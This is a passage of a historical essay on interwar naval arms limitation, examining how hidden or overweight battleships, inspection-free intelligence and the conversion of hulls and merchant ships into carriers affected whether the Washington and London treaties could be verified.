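Japan has its advantage for one year if the Americans find out after one year, and for three years if they find out after three. The four years of building cancel out, because both countries need them. In general, the advantage lasts for the time taken to discover the ship, plus any time the rival needs to prepare, plus the rival's building time, minus the cheat's building time. At the building speeds of the *North Carolina* and the *Yamato*, the Americans would have built their ship eight months faster. It would have arrived four months after the Japanese ship if they had found out after one year, and 28 months after it if they had found out after three.

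Slow building therefore helps because a cheat who is found out early has finished nothing, but it does not by itself shorten the advantage. A factory that made one weapon a month, by contrast, would finish twelve in a year of undiscovered work.

One hidden ship would give Japan a small advantage, raising its fleet from 60 per cent of the American number to 67 per cent. One more American ship would bring that down to 62.5 per cent, and a second to 59. If Japan hid three ships, it would have 12 to the Americans' 15, but the Americans could answer with more than three. In 1921 they had offered to give up 15 new capital ships, against Japan's 7. They could also have put off scrapping old ships, which would have filled part of the gap at once.

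One secret ship would have mattered more where the opposing forces were smaller. France and Italy were allowed five ships each, so a secret ship would have given one of them six to the other's five. Britain had to plan for both Europe and the Far East, and the official history describes plans for a separate fleet in each. If Britain had sent nine of its fifteen ships east, a tenth Japanese ship would have given Japan a lead instead of equal numbers.

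### When the answer comes too late

The year-by-year case assumes that the rival can start building at once. If every large slipway instead holds a lawful ship that will not be launched for two years, the advantage lasts three years after an early discovery and five after a late one. The slipways could have been full in this way if the navies had kept to the 1922 tables, with new keels every year from 1931. The building holiday left slipways empty, but gun makers and steelworks had less recent practice, so a rival might still have lost a year before laying a keel.

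A cheat could also have prepared before laying the keel. The treaty counted ships only once their keels were laid, and the replacement rules left out Hughes's proposed ban on making parts in advance. Suppose the cheat has its guns and armour ready and needs only three years from laying the keel, while the rival needs a year of preparation and four years of building. Even if the rival finds out one year after the cheat lays its keel, the cheat's extra ship is finished three years before the rival can match it.

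The treaties might have delayed a response further. The Washington treaty had no clause letting a power build an extra ship because another had cheated. A power that thought its security had changed could call a conference to amend the treaty by mutual agreement, but the earliest it could withdraw was the end of 1936, with two years' notice. A government might have treated a proven breach as releasing it from the limits, though it would first have had to convince its public and the other signatories. The 1936 treaty let its members exceed the limits if an outsider built larger ships, but in 1938 they took three months to agree on how far to go.

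The warning can be useless if a slow component has to be ordered before it comes, as happened with Britain's 1937 battleships. The 1936 treaty limited guns to 14 inches, but the limit was to rise to 16 inches unless all the Washington powers accepted it by April 1937. According to Navy General Board, the Admiralty expected Japan to refuse and wanted 16-inch guns for its next three battleships. Japanese diplomats would not confirm the refusal early, and the Admiralty had to order the guns by late 1936, so it ordered 14-inch ones. Japan refused in April 1937. The United States was working to a later schedule and could still put 16-inch guns on the *North Carolina*.

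## What rival navies could see without inspections

The value of a secret battleship depended largely on how soon a rival noticed it, and without inspections, rivals had to rely on ordinary intelligence work. Officials who called battleships hard to hide could mean that a rival would learn a ship was under construction, that it would know how many there were, or that it would know each ship's weight and guns. Between the wars, several navies were good at counting rival ships but bad at estimating their weight.

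### What officials expected to see

Coe and Vaynman collected the main official statements. In 1921 the British Admiralty thought it "would not be long" before it heard of a new battleship or submarine from one source or another. At the Washington conference the French said that a country could hardly lay a keel and prepare its dockyards "without the world knowing it".

The Admiralty made its most careful statement on the subject in 1932, when governments were debating inspections as part of a wider disarmament agreement. It called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for the number of ships and the size of their guns, because nobody could seriously doubt the facts. It was less sure about tonnage, where it thought spies would miss a small excess but readily detect a large one.

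The 1921 remark included submarines, which are small and designed to hide. If the Admiralty was right, rivals could learn that a yard was building even a small vessel. Like a battleship, a submarine is built on a slipway, among workers who talk and suppliers who expect payment. But hearing about one submarine is much easier than keeping an accurate count of several dozen.

### Why neither navy wanted inspectors

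The British and Americans had reasons to avoid inspections that had little to do with battleships. In a 1932 memorandum, the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far Britain's stocks of war material had fallen. Some were "dangerously low", which the Admiralty accepted only because other countries did not know. The minister in charge of the navy called this the "bareness of the cupboard". The government also worried about what its friends would learn. Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack in the Locarno treaty of 1925, and an inspector's report might have shown the French that the guarantee was worth little.

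The Americans thought inspection visits "would lose us more by the information we might give out", and especially feared that the Japanese would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. They seem to have decided this among themselves, since the 1968 study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency found no sign that the naval negotiators had considered a control agency.

The Admiralty did not want foreigners in its storehouses, so it had a motive to say that nobody needed to inspect them. Its confidence in 1932 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The ships themselves are a better test of what rivals could see without inspections.

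### Attachés, newspapers and compulsory reports

According to the 1968 study, the powers apparently planned to rely on their naval attachés, the officers they posted to embassies abroad. An attaché could attend launches, visit yards by invitation and talk to other officers. Newspapers reported contracts, launches and budget debates. Yearbooks such as *Jane's Fighting Ships* combined this material into lists with dimensions, guns and photographs, though many of the figures came from the ships' owners. Governments also used spies, but a popular account in *Shipping Wonders of the World* held that some of the most valuable intelligence work had nothing to do with ordinary espionage. It gave the example of British experts who followed German naval movements in the First World War by analysing information the Germans had let out.

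The admiralties seem to have been satisfied with what they learned, with one exception. Japan governed a large group of Pacific islands that the Washington treaty forbade it to fortify, and it allowed no naval observers and only a few civilians to tour them. American officers, who had at first scorned inspections, began to want them. The 1968 study found nothing in Japanese records to support their suspicions that Japan was fortifying the islands. Fortresses, like battleships, are large and slow to build, but rivals could not check for them without observers nearby, so Japan could not get credit for apparently keeping the rule.

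The treaties added reports from the governments themselves. The Washington treaty had required the dates, tonnage and main dimensions of each new capital ship. The 1936 treaty, in the NavWeaps text, required fifteen particulars at least four months before the keel, including:

- the designed horsepower and speed;
- the type of machinery and fuel;
- the number and calibre of all guns of 3 inches or more;
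- the number of torpedo tubes, and roughly how many aircraft the ship would carry.

If the design changed significantly before the keel was laid, the government had to report the change and wait another four months. Within a month of completion it had to send all the particulars again, so a government that understated a ship's weight had to do so in writing at least twice. Newspapers could not check the reports, which stayed confidential until the sender published them.

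These reports could not stop a government from lying, but they gave its rivals a definite figure to check. Horsepower and speed help with this, because a heavier ship of similar shape needs more power to go equally fast. Greece and Turkey in 1930, and Turkey and the Soviet Union in 1931, agreed only to give each other six months' notice before ordering or laying down a new warship, since their fleets were too different to limit by a ratio. Britain's 1935 naval agreement with Germany, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British, also included an exchange of information. The Admiralty had wanted the agreement partly to get concrete facts about German construction.

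### Four ships, declared and actual

| Ship | Declared tons | Actual tons (approximate) | What foreigners believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mogami*, Japanese cruiser, in service 1935 | 8,500 | 11,000 | British ship designers doubted the declared figure |
| *Littorio*, Italian battleship, 1940 | 35,000 | 40,700 | France still treated it as within the limit in April 1938 |
| *Bismarck*, German battleship, 1940 | 35,000 | 41,700 | Britain accepted the declared figure, though some intelligence officers suspected more |
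| *Yamato*, Japanese battleship, 1941 | None | 63,000 | Reports in early 1938 gave 43,000 to 46,000 |

In this table, the ships' actual weight exceeded their declared weight by about 30 per cent for the *Mogami*, 16 per cent for the *Littorio* and 19 per cent for the *Bismarck*. Pope (2018) gives both figures for the *Bismarck* in *The Sinking of The Bismarck*. The US Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Cruise of the Bismarck* gives the same declared weight and puts the fully loaded ship at nearly 50,000 tons.

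Experts could sometimes detect a false weight from the published details alone, as with the Japanese cruiser *Mogami*. Japan claimed to have fitted fifteen 6.1-inch guns and powerful engines into 8,500 tons. The head of British warship design reportedly said that the Japanese were either building in cardboard or lying. Excess weight mattered more for cruisers than for battleships, because the 1930 treaty limited Japan's total cruiser tonnage. If all four ships of the class were 2,500 tons too heavy, Japan had gained 10,000 tons, more than the declared weight of another ship of the class.

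Italy had also understated the weight of its cruisers. In 1936 an explosion damaged the *Gorizia*, officially a 10,000-ton ship, and it went into dry dock at Gibraltar. British staff there could measure the hull and concluded the ship was well over the limit. They were able to make what was in effect an inspection only because of the accident.

Honest builders also missed their targets. Britain designed the *King George V* for 35,000 tons, but the finished ship weighed about 36,700. Even an observer who could estimate a foreign battleship's weight to within 5 per cent would have struggled to tell a small fraud from an accidental overrun.

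### How the *Bismarck* passed as a smaller ship

The fullest account here of what the British knew about the *Bismarck* is an unsigned popular history on Weapons and Warfare, so it deserves some caution. According to this account, Germany declared in July 1936 a ship of 35,000 tons, 118 feet wide and with a draught of 26 feet. The finished ship was 68 feet longer and 15 feet wider than the *King George V*, so its hull covered about a quarter more water. It could have weighed the same only with a much shallower or more slender hull, which the declared draught made believable. The Royal Navy's chief designer concluded that Germany had planned the ship for the shallow Baltic, to fight the Russians.

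A hull of the *Bismarck*'s length and width sinks about one foot deeper for every 1,900 tons, so an extra 6,700 tons would add about three and a half feet to its draught. After the launch in 1939, a British diplomat in Hamburg noticed that the ship was "drawing a good deal more than she should". But an observer on the quay could see how deep the ship floated and not how much fuel it carried. Fuel did not count towards standard displacement, and the *Bismarck* weighed 9,200 tons more than its standard displacement when fully loaded. A deep draught was therefore grounds for suspicion, but it proved little unless the observer also knew how much fuel was aboard.

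Some officers had suspected the truth much earlier. In December 1936 Captain Troubridge, the naval attaché in Berlin, wrote that Germany would break the naval agreement when the time was ripe. The embassy did not pass that sentence on to the Foreign Office, possibly because the ambassador thought an attaché should keep to naval matters. By early 1937 members of the Naval Intelligence Division were arguing that the Germans had probably lied about the ship's weight, draught and guns. *'I Believe the Hun is Cheating'* (Maiolo, 1996) studies the Admiralty's technical intelligence on the German navy in these years. The British government wanted good relations with Germany and had limited money for ships, so it had little reason to pursue these suspicions.

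Some people still accepted the declared weight long after the war. An extract on the Battleship Bismarck Website records Admiral Raeder's own lawyer questioning him about warship displacement at the Nuremberg trials in May 1946. The 1968 study nevertheless concluded that the evidence did not support the charge that German capital ships had exceeded the agreed size. The figure of 41,700 tons contradicts that conclusion.

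The Admiralty's information about guns had been more reliable. Germany declared 14.8-inch guns for the *Bismarck* and fitted 15-inch ones, a trivial difference, and the guns of the *Mogami* and the *Littorio* matched what Japan and Italy had declared. But for the *Yamato*, foreign navies lacked reliable information even about the guns.

### Japan's refusal in 1938

Japan laid the keel of the *Yamato* in November 1937, ten months after the older treaties had expired. It had not signed the 1936 treaty, so the ship broke no agreement, but Japan still tried to hide it. The navy built the *Yamato* in a screened dock at Kure. The Nagasaki yard hung rope curtains around the slipway for its sister ship, the *Musashi*, and a new warehouse blocked the view from the British and American consulates. The navy officially called the ships' 18.1-inch guns 16-inch guns.

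Article 25 of the 1936 treaty, the escalator clause, let members exceed the treaty's limits if a country outside it authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke them. The member had to notify the others, give its reasons and consult them for up to three months. In 1937 Britain planned to ask Japan to accept the 14-inch gun limit and to do nothing that would force other powers to use the clause, according to a telegram published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

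On 5 February 1938, three months after Japan laid the *Yamato*'s keel, Britain sent Japan a note about its building plans, and France and the United States sent similar ones. A press report, *Strong Cruisers* (Papers Past), called the British note virtually an ultimatum, under which Britain would invoke the clause unless Japan disclosed its plans. Time magazine reported that the three governments had heard of Japanese battleships of 46,000 tons. In the Commons, the MP Cocks asked about a suggested figure of 43,000 tons (Hansard, 1938).

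An official of the Japanese Admiralty told the press that promising to stay within 35,000 tons would be a step back towards "the yoke of the ratio system". Japan had left the treaties largely to escape that ratio. On 12 February, eight days before the deadline, its government replied that it could not give the information and assurances Britain wanted. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, reported the reply to the Commons two days later (Hansard, 1938).

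The refusal made the other powers more suspicious, but it was not proof. On 8 March the American secretary of state told his embassy in London that the United States wished to invoke the clause, with no upper limit on the size or guns of its battleships. In the same telegram, published by the Office of the Historian as *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), he admitted that using Article 25 was "open to serious objection" because there was "no completely convincing evidence" for it.

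The British wanted the new limit to be as low as possible. According to a digest of that month's cables, in a file on The Black Vault, the Admiralty favoured about 42,000 tons, enough for a balanced ship with nine 16-inch guns. It thought the next logical step was 47,000 tons and twelve guns. On 30 June the three powers settled on 45,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and Britain said it would keep its own ships to 40,000 tons for the time being.

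The new limit was close to the rumoured weight of the Japanese ships but about 18,000 tons below the real weight of the *Yamato*. The United States designed its *Iowa* class to the new limit. Within three months of the *Yamato*'s keel being laid, rival governments had heard enough to ask about the ships' size, but sixteen years of reading reports and attending launches had not led them to guess that a ship would weigh almost twice the old limit.

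Japanese naval circles were telling the press that American escalation would compel Japan to build bigger ships, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, but the *Yamato* had already been under construction for almost five months. According to the same report, France undertook to keep to 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit. France did not know that this condition had already been met, since Italy had launched the *Littorio* the previous summer and Germany was building the *Bismarck*, both over the limit.

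### Whether the errors mattered

Historians know of no capital ship that a treaty power completed in secret while the treaties were in force. This gives only limited support to the Admiralty's view that numbers were easy to check, because no power is known to have tried. The building holiday also made breaches easier to detect than ordinary counting would have. For most of the period, almost any new battleship keel in the three largest navies would have been a breach, so an attaché could recognise a breach without knowing the exact total.

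A navy that understated its ships' weights got stronger ships rather than more of them, but the excess could add up to another ship's worth of tonnage. Germany's agreement with Britain left it room for about five capital ships. If all five had been as overweight as the *Bismarck*, the excess would have totaled 33,500 tons, nearly enough for a sixth ship of the declared size. The Admiralty had expected to catch a large excess and regarded a small one as marginal, but the *Bismarck*'s 6,700 extra tons went officially unchallenged.

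In May 1941 the *Bismarck* sank the *Hood*, which the Washington treaty had listed at 41,200 tons, almost exactly the German ship's real weight. The *Hood* was about twenty years older, so German cheating on tonnage can hardly explain the result. Britain sent several battleships and two aircraft carriers after the *Bismarck* and sank it three days later. Trusting the declared figures still put Britain at a disadvantage, because it held its new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns while Germany and Italy were building larger ones.

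The error about the *Yamato* was much bigger and could have been serious in the gun battle that both navies had planned for. The *Yamato*'s shells weighed about 3,200 pounds, while the heaviest American ones weighed 2,700. But the *Yamato* and the *Musashi* never fought a new American battleship, and carrier aircraft sank them both.

*Blinded by the Rising Sun*, a University of Calgary thesis on American intelligence about Japan between the wars, gives another reason why such mistakes were survivable. American assessments of Japanese tactics and technology were flawed, but those of Japan's industry and strategic position were highly accurate. The thesis argues that the industrial assessments mattered far more because the United States was planning for a long war of attrition. Japan finished two *Yamato*-class battleships, while the United States put ten new battleships into service between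 1941 and 1944.

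## Converted ships: whether battleships had civilian equivalents

A rival could count another navy's battleships correctly and still misjudge its strength if that navy could quickly turn other ships into battleships. Between 1922 and 1945, navies made aircraft carriers out of unfinished battleships, restored a disarmed battleship, and put guns or flight decks on liners, tankers and cargo ships. Several navies made carriers out of merchant ships, but none made a battleship out of one.

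### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, so knowing that a weapon has a civilian equivalent tells us little about it. They instead measure distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell the military form of a technology from the civilian one, and integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

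They judge distinguishability by four attributes:

- physical characteristics, such as size, shape and materials;
- development pathways, meaning whether a country makes the weapon with different equipment and methods from the civilian product;
- deployment patterns, meaning whether armed forces use it in visibly different places and ways;
- conversion speed, meaning how fast a government could turn the civilian thing into the military one.

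When distinguishability is low, states need closer monitoring to catch cheating. When integration is high, they have more to lose from inspections, because inspectors see things the agreement does not cover. In Vaynman and Volpe's example, an inspector checking battleships at a shipyard would also learn about other warships and merchant ships. They expect arms control to have the best prospects when a weapon is easy to distinguish and has few uses, and the worst when it is hard to distinguish and widely used. When a weapon is easy to distinguish but widely used, they expect states to avoid intrusive inspections and often rely on their own intelligence, as the naval powers did.

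They scored 24 weapon technologies, and scored some of them separately for different periods. Long-range rockets, for example, score low on distinguishability until 1970, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flight and for missiles. The rockets score high afterwards, when missiles had gone into silos. Metal ships have a single entry from 1869 to 2020 and score high on both distinguishability and integration.

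In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe give three reasons for the high score on distinguishability. Warships have heavy guns, armour and advanced engines. Yards build them individually, while commercial yards mass-produce simpler hulls. Warships and merchant ships also sail under different flags and do different work. A footnote lists two wartime exceptions. Q-ships were armed vessels that navies disguised as merchant ships to lure submarines to the surface. Merchant aircraft carriers were tankers and grain ships that Britain fitted with flight decks in the Second World War.

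These reasons cover the first three attributes but not conversion speed, where the naval record supports the high score least well. The contrast in building methods, which the appendix supports with a 2005 study, also fits modern yards better than those of the 1930s. Between the wars, yards built each large liner individually, and some of the same yards built battleships. John Brown on the Clyde built the liner *Queen Mary* and, a few years later, the battleship *Duke of York*. The appendix also lists a 1907 agreement on converting merchant ships into warships, so governments had already seen a need for rules about conversion.

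### Unfinished battleships as aircraft carriers

Article IX of the Washington treaty let each power save money by converting two hulls due for scrapping into carriers, and it raised the limit for these ships from 27,000 tons to 33,000. The converted ships still counted towards each power's carrier total. They could carry no more than eight guns above 6 inches, while other carriers could have ten. Naval Gazing explains the limit on carriers' guns as a way to stop anyone from building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier.

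The table lists the main warships converted to carriers after the treaty. The figures are approximate, and the tonnages of the two Japanese ships from the 1920s are the declared ones.

| Ship | Began as | Converted | Months | Tons | Knots | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington*, *Saratoga* (United States) | Battlecruisers | 1922–1927 | 65 | 36,000 | 33–34 | 80 |
| *Akagi* (Japan) | Battlecruiser | 1923–1927 | 40 | 26,900 | 32 | 60 |
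| *Kaga* (Japan) | Battleship | 1923–1928 | 51 | 26,900 | 27 | 60 |
| *Béarn* (France) | Battleship | 1923–1927 | 45 | 22,100 | 21 | 40 |
| *Courageous*, *Glorious* (Britain) | Large cruisers with 15-inch guns | 1924–1930 | 44 and 73 | 22,500 | 30 | 48 |
| *Shinano* (Japan) | Battleship | 1942–1944 | 28 | 64,800 | 27 | 47 |

Conversion did not save much time. The US Navy's senior advisory board issued its requirements for the American pair on 17 February 1922, eleven days after the signing, according to the Naval Historical Center. The yards had already built between a quarter and a third of each ship, yet they needed more than five years to finish them as carriers. The *Yorktown*, designed as a carrier from the start, took 40 months to build after its keel was laid.

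The converted ships were nevertheless very good carriers. In *Some Aspects of Carrier and Cruiser Design* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1930), an officer praised the pair's sustained speed, heavy guns and "enormous airplane capacity". The *Lexington* had covered 770 nautical miles in a day, an average of 32 knots, when most battleships could reach little more than 20 knots.

The two American carriers exceeded Article IX's limit of 33,000 tons. Naval Gazing reports that designers could not make them effective within that limit, and the finished ships weighed about 36,000 tons. The United States claimed the extra weight under the 3,000-ton allowance for protection against air and submarine attack. This was a generous reading, because the treaty text, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, applies the allowance to "retained" ships and "existing tonnage", and the two carriers did not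 yet exist in 1922. The navy kept listing them at 33,000 tons, with a note, and ibiblio's online warship list, *CV-3 USS Saratoga* (1997), still gives that figure.

The allowance also affected which carriers the navy could build later. A history of American carriers on the Federation of American Scientists website counts the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* as 66,000 tons of the country's 135,000, leaving 69,000. In 1927 the navy's planners proposed using all of this for five carriers of 13,800 tons each. The navy instead built the *Ranger*, *Yorktown*, *Enterprise* and *Wasp*, which together came to about 68,800 tons. If the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* had counted at 36,000 tons each, only about 9,000 tons would have been left for the 14,700-ton *Wasp*.

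Japan first chose two battlecruisers to convert, the *Akagi* and the *Amagi*. An earthquake wrecked the *Amagi* on its slipway in September 1923, so Japan used the *Kaga*, a battleship hull it had been due to scrap. Later it rebuilt both carriers. Somogyi and Blanton say the purpose was to carry more aircraft, but the treaty allowed navies to reconstruct carriers only to protect them against air and submarine attack. By most accounts the *Kaga* weighed about 38,000 tons when the work ended in 1935, with the treaty still in force. That exceeded the 33,000-ton limit even with an extra 3,000 tons added. The *Akagi* reached about 36,500 tons in 1938, after the treaty had expired.

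The *Béarn* often appears in lists of Article IX conversions, but France did not need Article IX to convert it. The article covered ships that powers had to scrap under Article II, and the general scrapping order in Article II named only the United States, the British Empire and Japan. The *Béarn* was also below the normal 27,000-ton limit for carriers. Almost the only requirement was therefore that it fit within France's total carrier tonnage. At 21 knots, it was too slow to be much use to a fast fleet.

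No treaty applied to the *Shinano*. Japan laid it down in 1940 as the third *Yamato*-class battleship and decided to finish it as a carrier after losing four carriers at Midway in June 1942. It was by far the heaviest carrier of the war, but it had room for fewer aircraft of its own than some converted liners. An American submarine sank it in November 1944, ten days after it entered service.

These conversions did not make battleships harder to count, because each one took several years in a large yard and used up a hull that could have become a battleship. Nobody turned a carrier back into a battleship. The conversions did make the limit on carriers looser than it looked.

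### The *Hiei* becomes a battleship again

The *Hiei* was one of three old capital ships that the 1930 treaty allowed navies to keep for training. Britain kept the *Iron Duke* and the United States the *Wyoming* on the same terms, with less armour, fewer boilers and no more than three turrets. All three navies promised not to use the ships for combat.

Under the three-turret rule, as given on NavWeaps, the *Wyoming* lost three of its six turrets, the *Iron Duke* two of five, and the *Hiei* one of four. As under the 1922 treaty, the owners could store the guns they removed. They could also store the armour and leave disabled boilers on board.

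Britain and the United States never restored their ships. Both had been built for about 21 knots, and by the late 1930s they were too slow and too old to be worth the cost. Japan did restore the *Hiei*, a battlecruiser whose three sister ships it was already rebuilding as fast battleships. Work began at the end of 1936, as the treaties expired, and ended in January 1940. Japan put back the ship's fourth turret and armour and installed new engines that gave it nearly 30 knots.

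Rebuilding the *Hiei* took about 38 months, against 49 for building the *Yamato*. Part of that time went on modernisation that its sister ships had also needed, so restoring only the missing parts would probably have taken less. The *Hiei* became Japan's tenth battleship almost two years before the *Yamato* entered service. It escorted the carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor, and American ships and aircraft sank it off Guadalcanal in November 1942.

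Japan broke no treaty, since none bound it by the time the ship was ready, but the 1930 rules had in effect let it keep a battleship in reserve. The disarmed *Hiei* was easily distinguishable from a working battleship. The problem was that its disarmament could be reversed, which the scores do not capture because they compare military with civilian technology. A navy that sank or broke up a ship under the 1922 rules would have had to build a new one.

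Japan's advantage was limited because each of the three largest navies had only one ship in this position. The ships' names were well known, and a rival could have watched the yard. A treaty that let each navy keep five such ships would have been much riskier.

### Liners with guns

Britain took over about fifty liners in 1939 and 1940 and armed them as cruisers, mainly to patrol and escort convoys. The conversions took little work. The navy requisitioned the *Rawalpindi* in late August 1939, gave it eight old 6-inch guns and had it on patrol that autumn. The ship was 16,700 gross tons, a measure of enclosed space rather than weight, and could make about 17 knots.

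On 23 November the *Rawalpindi* met the German battleships *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* between Iceland and the Faroes. The *Scharnhorst* could make 31 knots, so the *Rawalpindi* could not escape. One salvo from the *Scharnhorst*'s nine 11-inch guns weighed about 6,500 pounds. The *Rawalpindi*'s eight guns could have fired 800 pounds together if all of them had been able to point the same way. The German ships sank it in well under an hour, killing about 240 of its crew.

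The *Jervis Bay*, a slower liner with guns of the same size, was the only escort of a convoy of 37 ships when the *Admiral Scheer* attacked on 5 November 1940. The *Admiral Scheer* was a sister of the *Deutschland*, with six 11-inch guns. The *Jervis Bay* steered towards it, and the fight lasted a little over twenty minutes. Most of the convoy scattered and got away, but the Germans caught five merchant ships. The liner usefully delayed the attack, but neither action suggests that a converted liner could replace a warship with heavy guns.

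Converted merchant ships did better against smaller warships when they could get close. In November 1941 the *Kormoran*, a German cargo ship with hidden 5.9-inch guns, passed itself off as a Dutch merchant ship until the Australian cruiser *Sydney* had come within about a mile. It then opened fire, and the *Sydney* sank with its entire crew of 645. The *Kormoran* was lost too. This is a clear case of low distinguishability at sea that Vaynman and Volpe's footnote omits. The attack succeeded because the *Sydney* approached a ship it had not identified, and because a cruiser's armour was thin enough for 5.9-inch shells to do serious damage at that range.

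### Why no liner became a battleship

An armed liner might have counted as a capital ship by weight alone, since the *Rawalpindi*, for example, was almost certainly above the 1922 treaty's 10,000-ton threshold. The treaty exempted merchant ships that supported a fleet without fighting, but not ones that a government took over in peacetime for fighting. A navy that armed a large new liner in peacetime would therefore have risked giving up battleship tonnage for a much weaker ship. The rule mattered less in wartime, because the treaty let a power at war suspend most of its obligations.

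A fighting battleship was a different matter, because the parts that a liner lacked were the difficult ones.

Armour was the largest item, and the *King George V* carried about 12,500 tons of it, roughly a third of the ship's weight. A merchant ship can carry thousands of tons of cargo low in its holds, but it is not built to carry that weight along its sides and over its deck. Liners also had tall, thin superstructures, large open spaces inside and less protection against flooding than battleships.

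Guns were nearly as hard to install. One British twin 15-inch mounting weighed about 770 tons and turned on an armoured tube that went down through several decks to the magazines, so a yard would have had to cut the ship open and rebuild its frame to fit one. The only preparation the 1922 treaty allowed for arming merchant ships in peacetime was stiffening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches, but that rule hardly mattered for a battleship's guns, because no stiffened deck would have carried them.

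Most merchant ships were too slow to convert into battleships, since cargo ships of the period often made 10 to 15 knots. The best liners were fast enough, and the *Queen Mary* could make about 30 knots, slightly more than the battleship *King George V*. Only a handful of liners were this fast, and all were famous ships that ran to a published timetable.

Converting a liner into a battleship would have saved a navy from having to build a hull and engines. But the navy would still have had to order the heavy guns and armour, wait for them and fit them to an unsuitable hull. With the same guns and armour, it could have built a proper battleship, possibly not much later. This explains better than any treaty rule why nobody tried such a conversion.

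Even in wartime, navies that were short of battleships did not try to convert merchant ships into them. They had good reason to look for a faster way than building new ones. Naval Gazing notes that no proper battleship fought in a war that its owner had already entered when the ship was laid down.

### Liners, tankers and cargo ships as carriers

A carrier needs a long deck, a hangar, fuel and reasonable speed. A merchant hull can supply much of this, and the aircraft, which do the fighting, are built separately. Britain showed this before the treaties with the *Argus*, completed in 1918, which began as an Italian liner and became the first carrier with a full-length flat deck. The first American carrier, the *Langley*, had been a naval coal ship.

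The table gives some examples from the Second World War, again with approximate figures.

| Ship | Began as | Converted | Months | Tons | Knots | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Junyo*, *Hiyo* (Japan) | Unfinished liners | 1941–1942 | 15 and 17 | 24,100 | 25 | 53 |
| *Taiyo* (Japan) | Liner | 1941 | 4 | 17,800 | 21 | 27 |
| *Sangamon* (United States) | Tanker | 1942 | 6 | 11,400 | 18 | 30 |
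| *Long Island* (United States) | Cargo ship | 1941 | 3 | 8,000 | 16 | 20 |

The *Junyo* and *Hiyo* came closest to being fleet carriers. Japan's navy had subsidised them as liners with conversion in mind, and it bought them in February 1941, before either was afloat. The months in the table run from the purchase. Both were still clearly worse than the *Shokaku*, which was designed as a carrier and weighed only slightly more, but carried 72 aircraft and could make 34 knots.

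The *Sangamon* and the *Long Island* were escort carriers, small and slow ships that protected convoys, ferried aircraft and supported landings. On 6 March 1941 the US Navy took over the cargo ship that became the *Long Island*, and commissioned it 88 days later. American yards produced 122 escort carriers during the war, converting many from merchant hulls and building most of the others new, to similar designs. Together they totalled roughly a million tons, about seven times the carrier tonnage the Washington treaty allowed the United States.

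Britain's merchant aircraft carriers combined military and civilian roles more than any other converted ships. Each of the 19 ships had three or four aircraft and still carried grain or oil under the civilian flag. On Vaynman and Volpe's four attributes, they differ from ordinary tankers mainly in having a flight deck.

Japan also designed several submarine tenders, which are supply ships for submarines, so that it could turn them into carriers. Between 1940 and 1942 it converted three of them into the *Zuiho*, *Shoho* and *Ryuho*, which each carried about 30 aircraft. The 1930 treaty had exempted support ships that met certain conditions, including a top speed of no more than 20 knots and no equipment for landing aircraft. A tender of this kind could stay off the carrier list until its owner converted it, which took about a year.

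A single high score for all metal ships therefore obscures a large difference between battleships and carriers. Battleships deserve the score on every attribute, including conversion speed, because nobody managed to convert a civilian ship into one. Carriers had a distinctive shape once finished, but a government could make a slow one from a cargo ship in three months and a fairly good one from a liner in a little over a year. Scoring the two separately, as Vaynman and Volpe already do for submarines, would be more accurate.

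### Whether carriers undid the limits on battleships

At the battles of the Coral Sea in May 1942 and Midway in June, carrier aircraft did almost all the damage, and the opposing fleets never came within gun range. If carriers decided the naval war, the treaties had firmly limited battleships but only loosely limited the more important ship, which, unlike a battleship, could be improvised.

Good evidence supports this objection. Somogyi and Blanton argue that the Washington treaty helped the carrier's rise, because it left navies little room for battleships and a nearly empty allowance for carriers. Two of the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, began as capital ships. After Japan lost both at Midway, the *Junyo* and *Hiyo* were two of its four large carriers, with about 42 per cent of the aircraft capacity. A correct count of Japan's carriers in 1940 would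 have left out both, because they were still liners on the slipway.

The objection is weaker as a criticism of the treaties while they were in force. The powers counted the converted capital ships as carriers, though some at too low a weight, and no signatory turned a merchant ship into a carrier before the end of 1936. The negotiators knew such conversions were possible, because the *Argus* was already in service when they met, and the treaty classed it as an experimental carrier. They limited carriers anyway, without inspectors, and the signatories broadly kept to the totals apart from the *Kaga*'s extra weight. This is evidence that a weapon doesn't strictly need to lack a civilian equivalent to be limited.

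Governments may have tolerated uncertainty about how many carriers a rival could improvise from civilian ships because they still saw carriers as helpers for the battle fleet, not as decisive weapons. That view was harder to hold by the late 1930s, but Japan had already left the treaties, so nobody tested whether a carrier limit would have held once both sides thought carriers would win the war.

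Almost no merchant ship was fast enough to become a fleet carrier, which needed about 30 knots to work with other carriers and to launch heavily loaded aircraft in light winds. The main carrier battles of 1942 involved mostly purpose-built carriers and converted capital ships, with the *Junyo* as the chief exception.

Battleships and escort carriers met directly only once, off the Philippine island of Samar on 25 October 1944. Four Japanese battleships, including the *Yamato*, surprised six American escort carriers that could make only about 19 knots. The battleships had cruisers and destroyers with them, and gunfire sank one of the carriers, the *Gambier Bay*. Aircraft and the carriers' small escorts fought back, the Japanese lost three heavy cruisers, and their admiral withdrew. A rival who had counted only battleships would have badly misjudged the fight. Still, the battle does not show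 that six escort carriers were a match for a battleship, because aircraft from other escort carriers nearby had joined in and historians still argue about why the admiral withdrew.

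## Whether easy counting explains the agreements

The Washington treaty limited carriers as well as battleships, although a navy could improvise a carrier from a merchant ship. But no agreement between the wars limited the great powers' armies or air forces by mutual consent. Coe and Vaynman attribute this difference between naval and other forces to what rivals could observe without inspectors. Their explanation is the strongest version of the claim that easy counting made the naval treaties possible.

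### How much a rival may see

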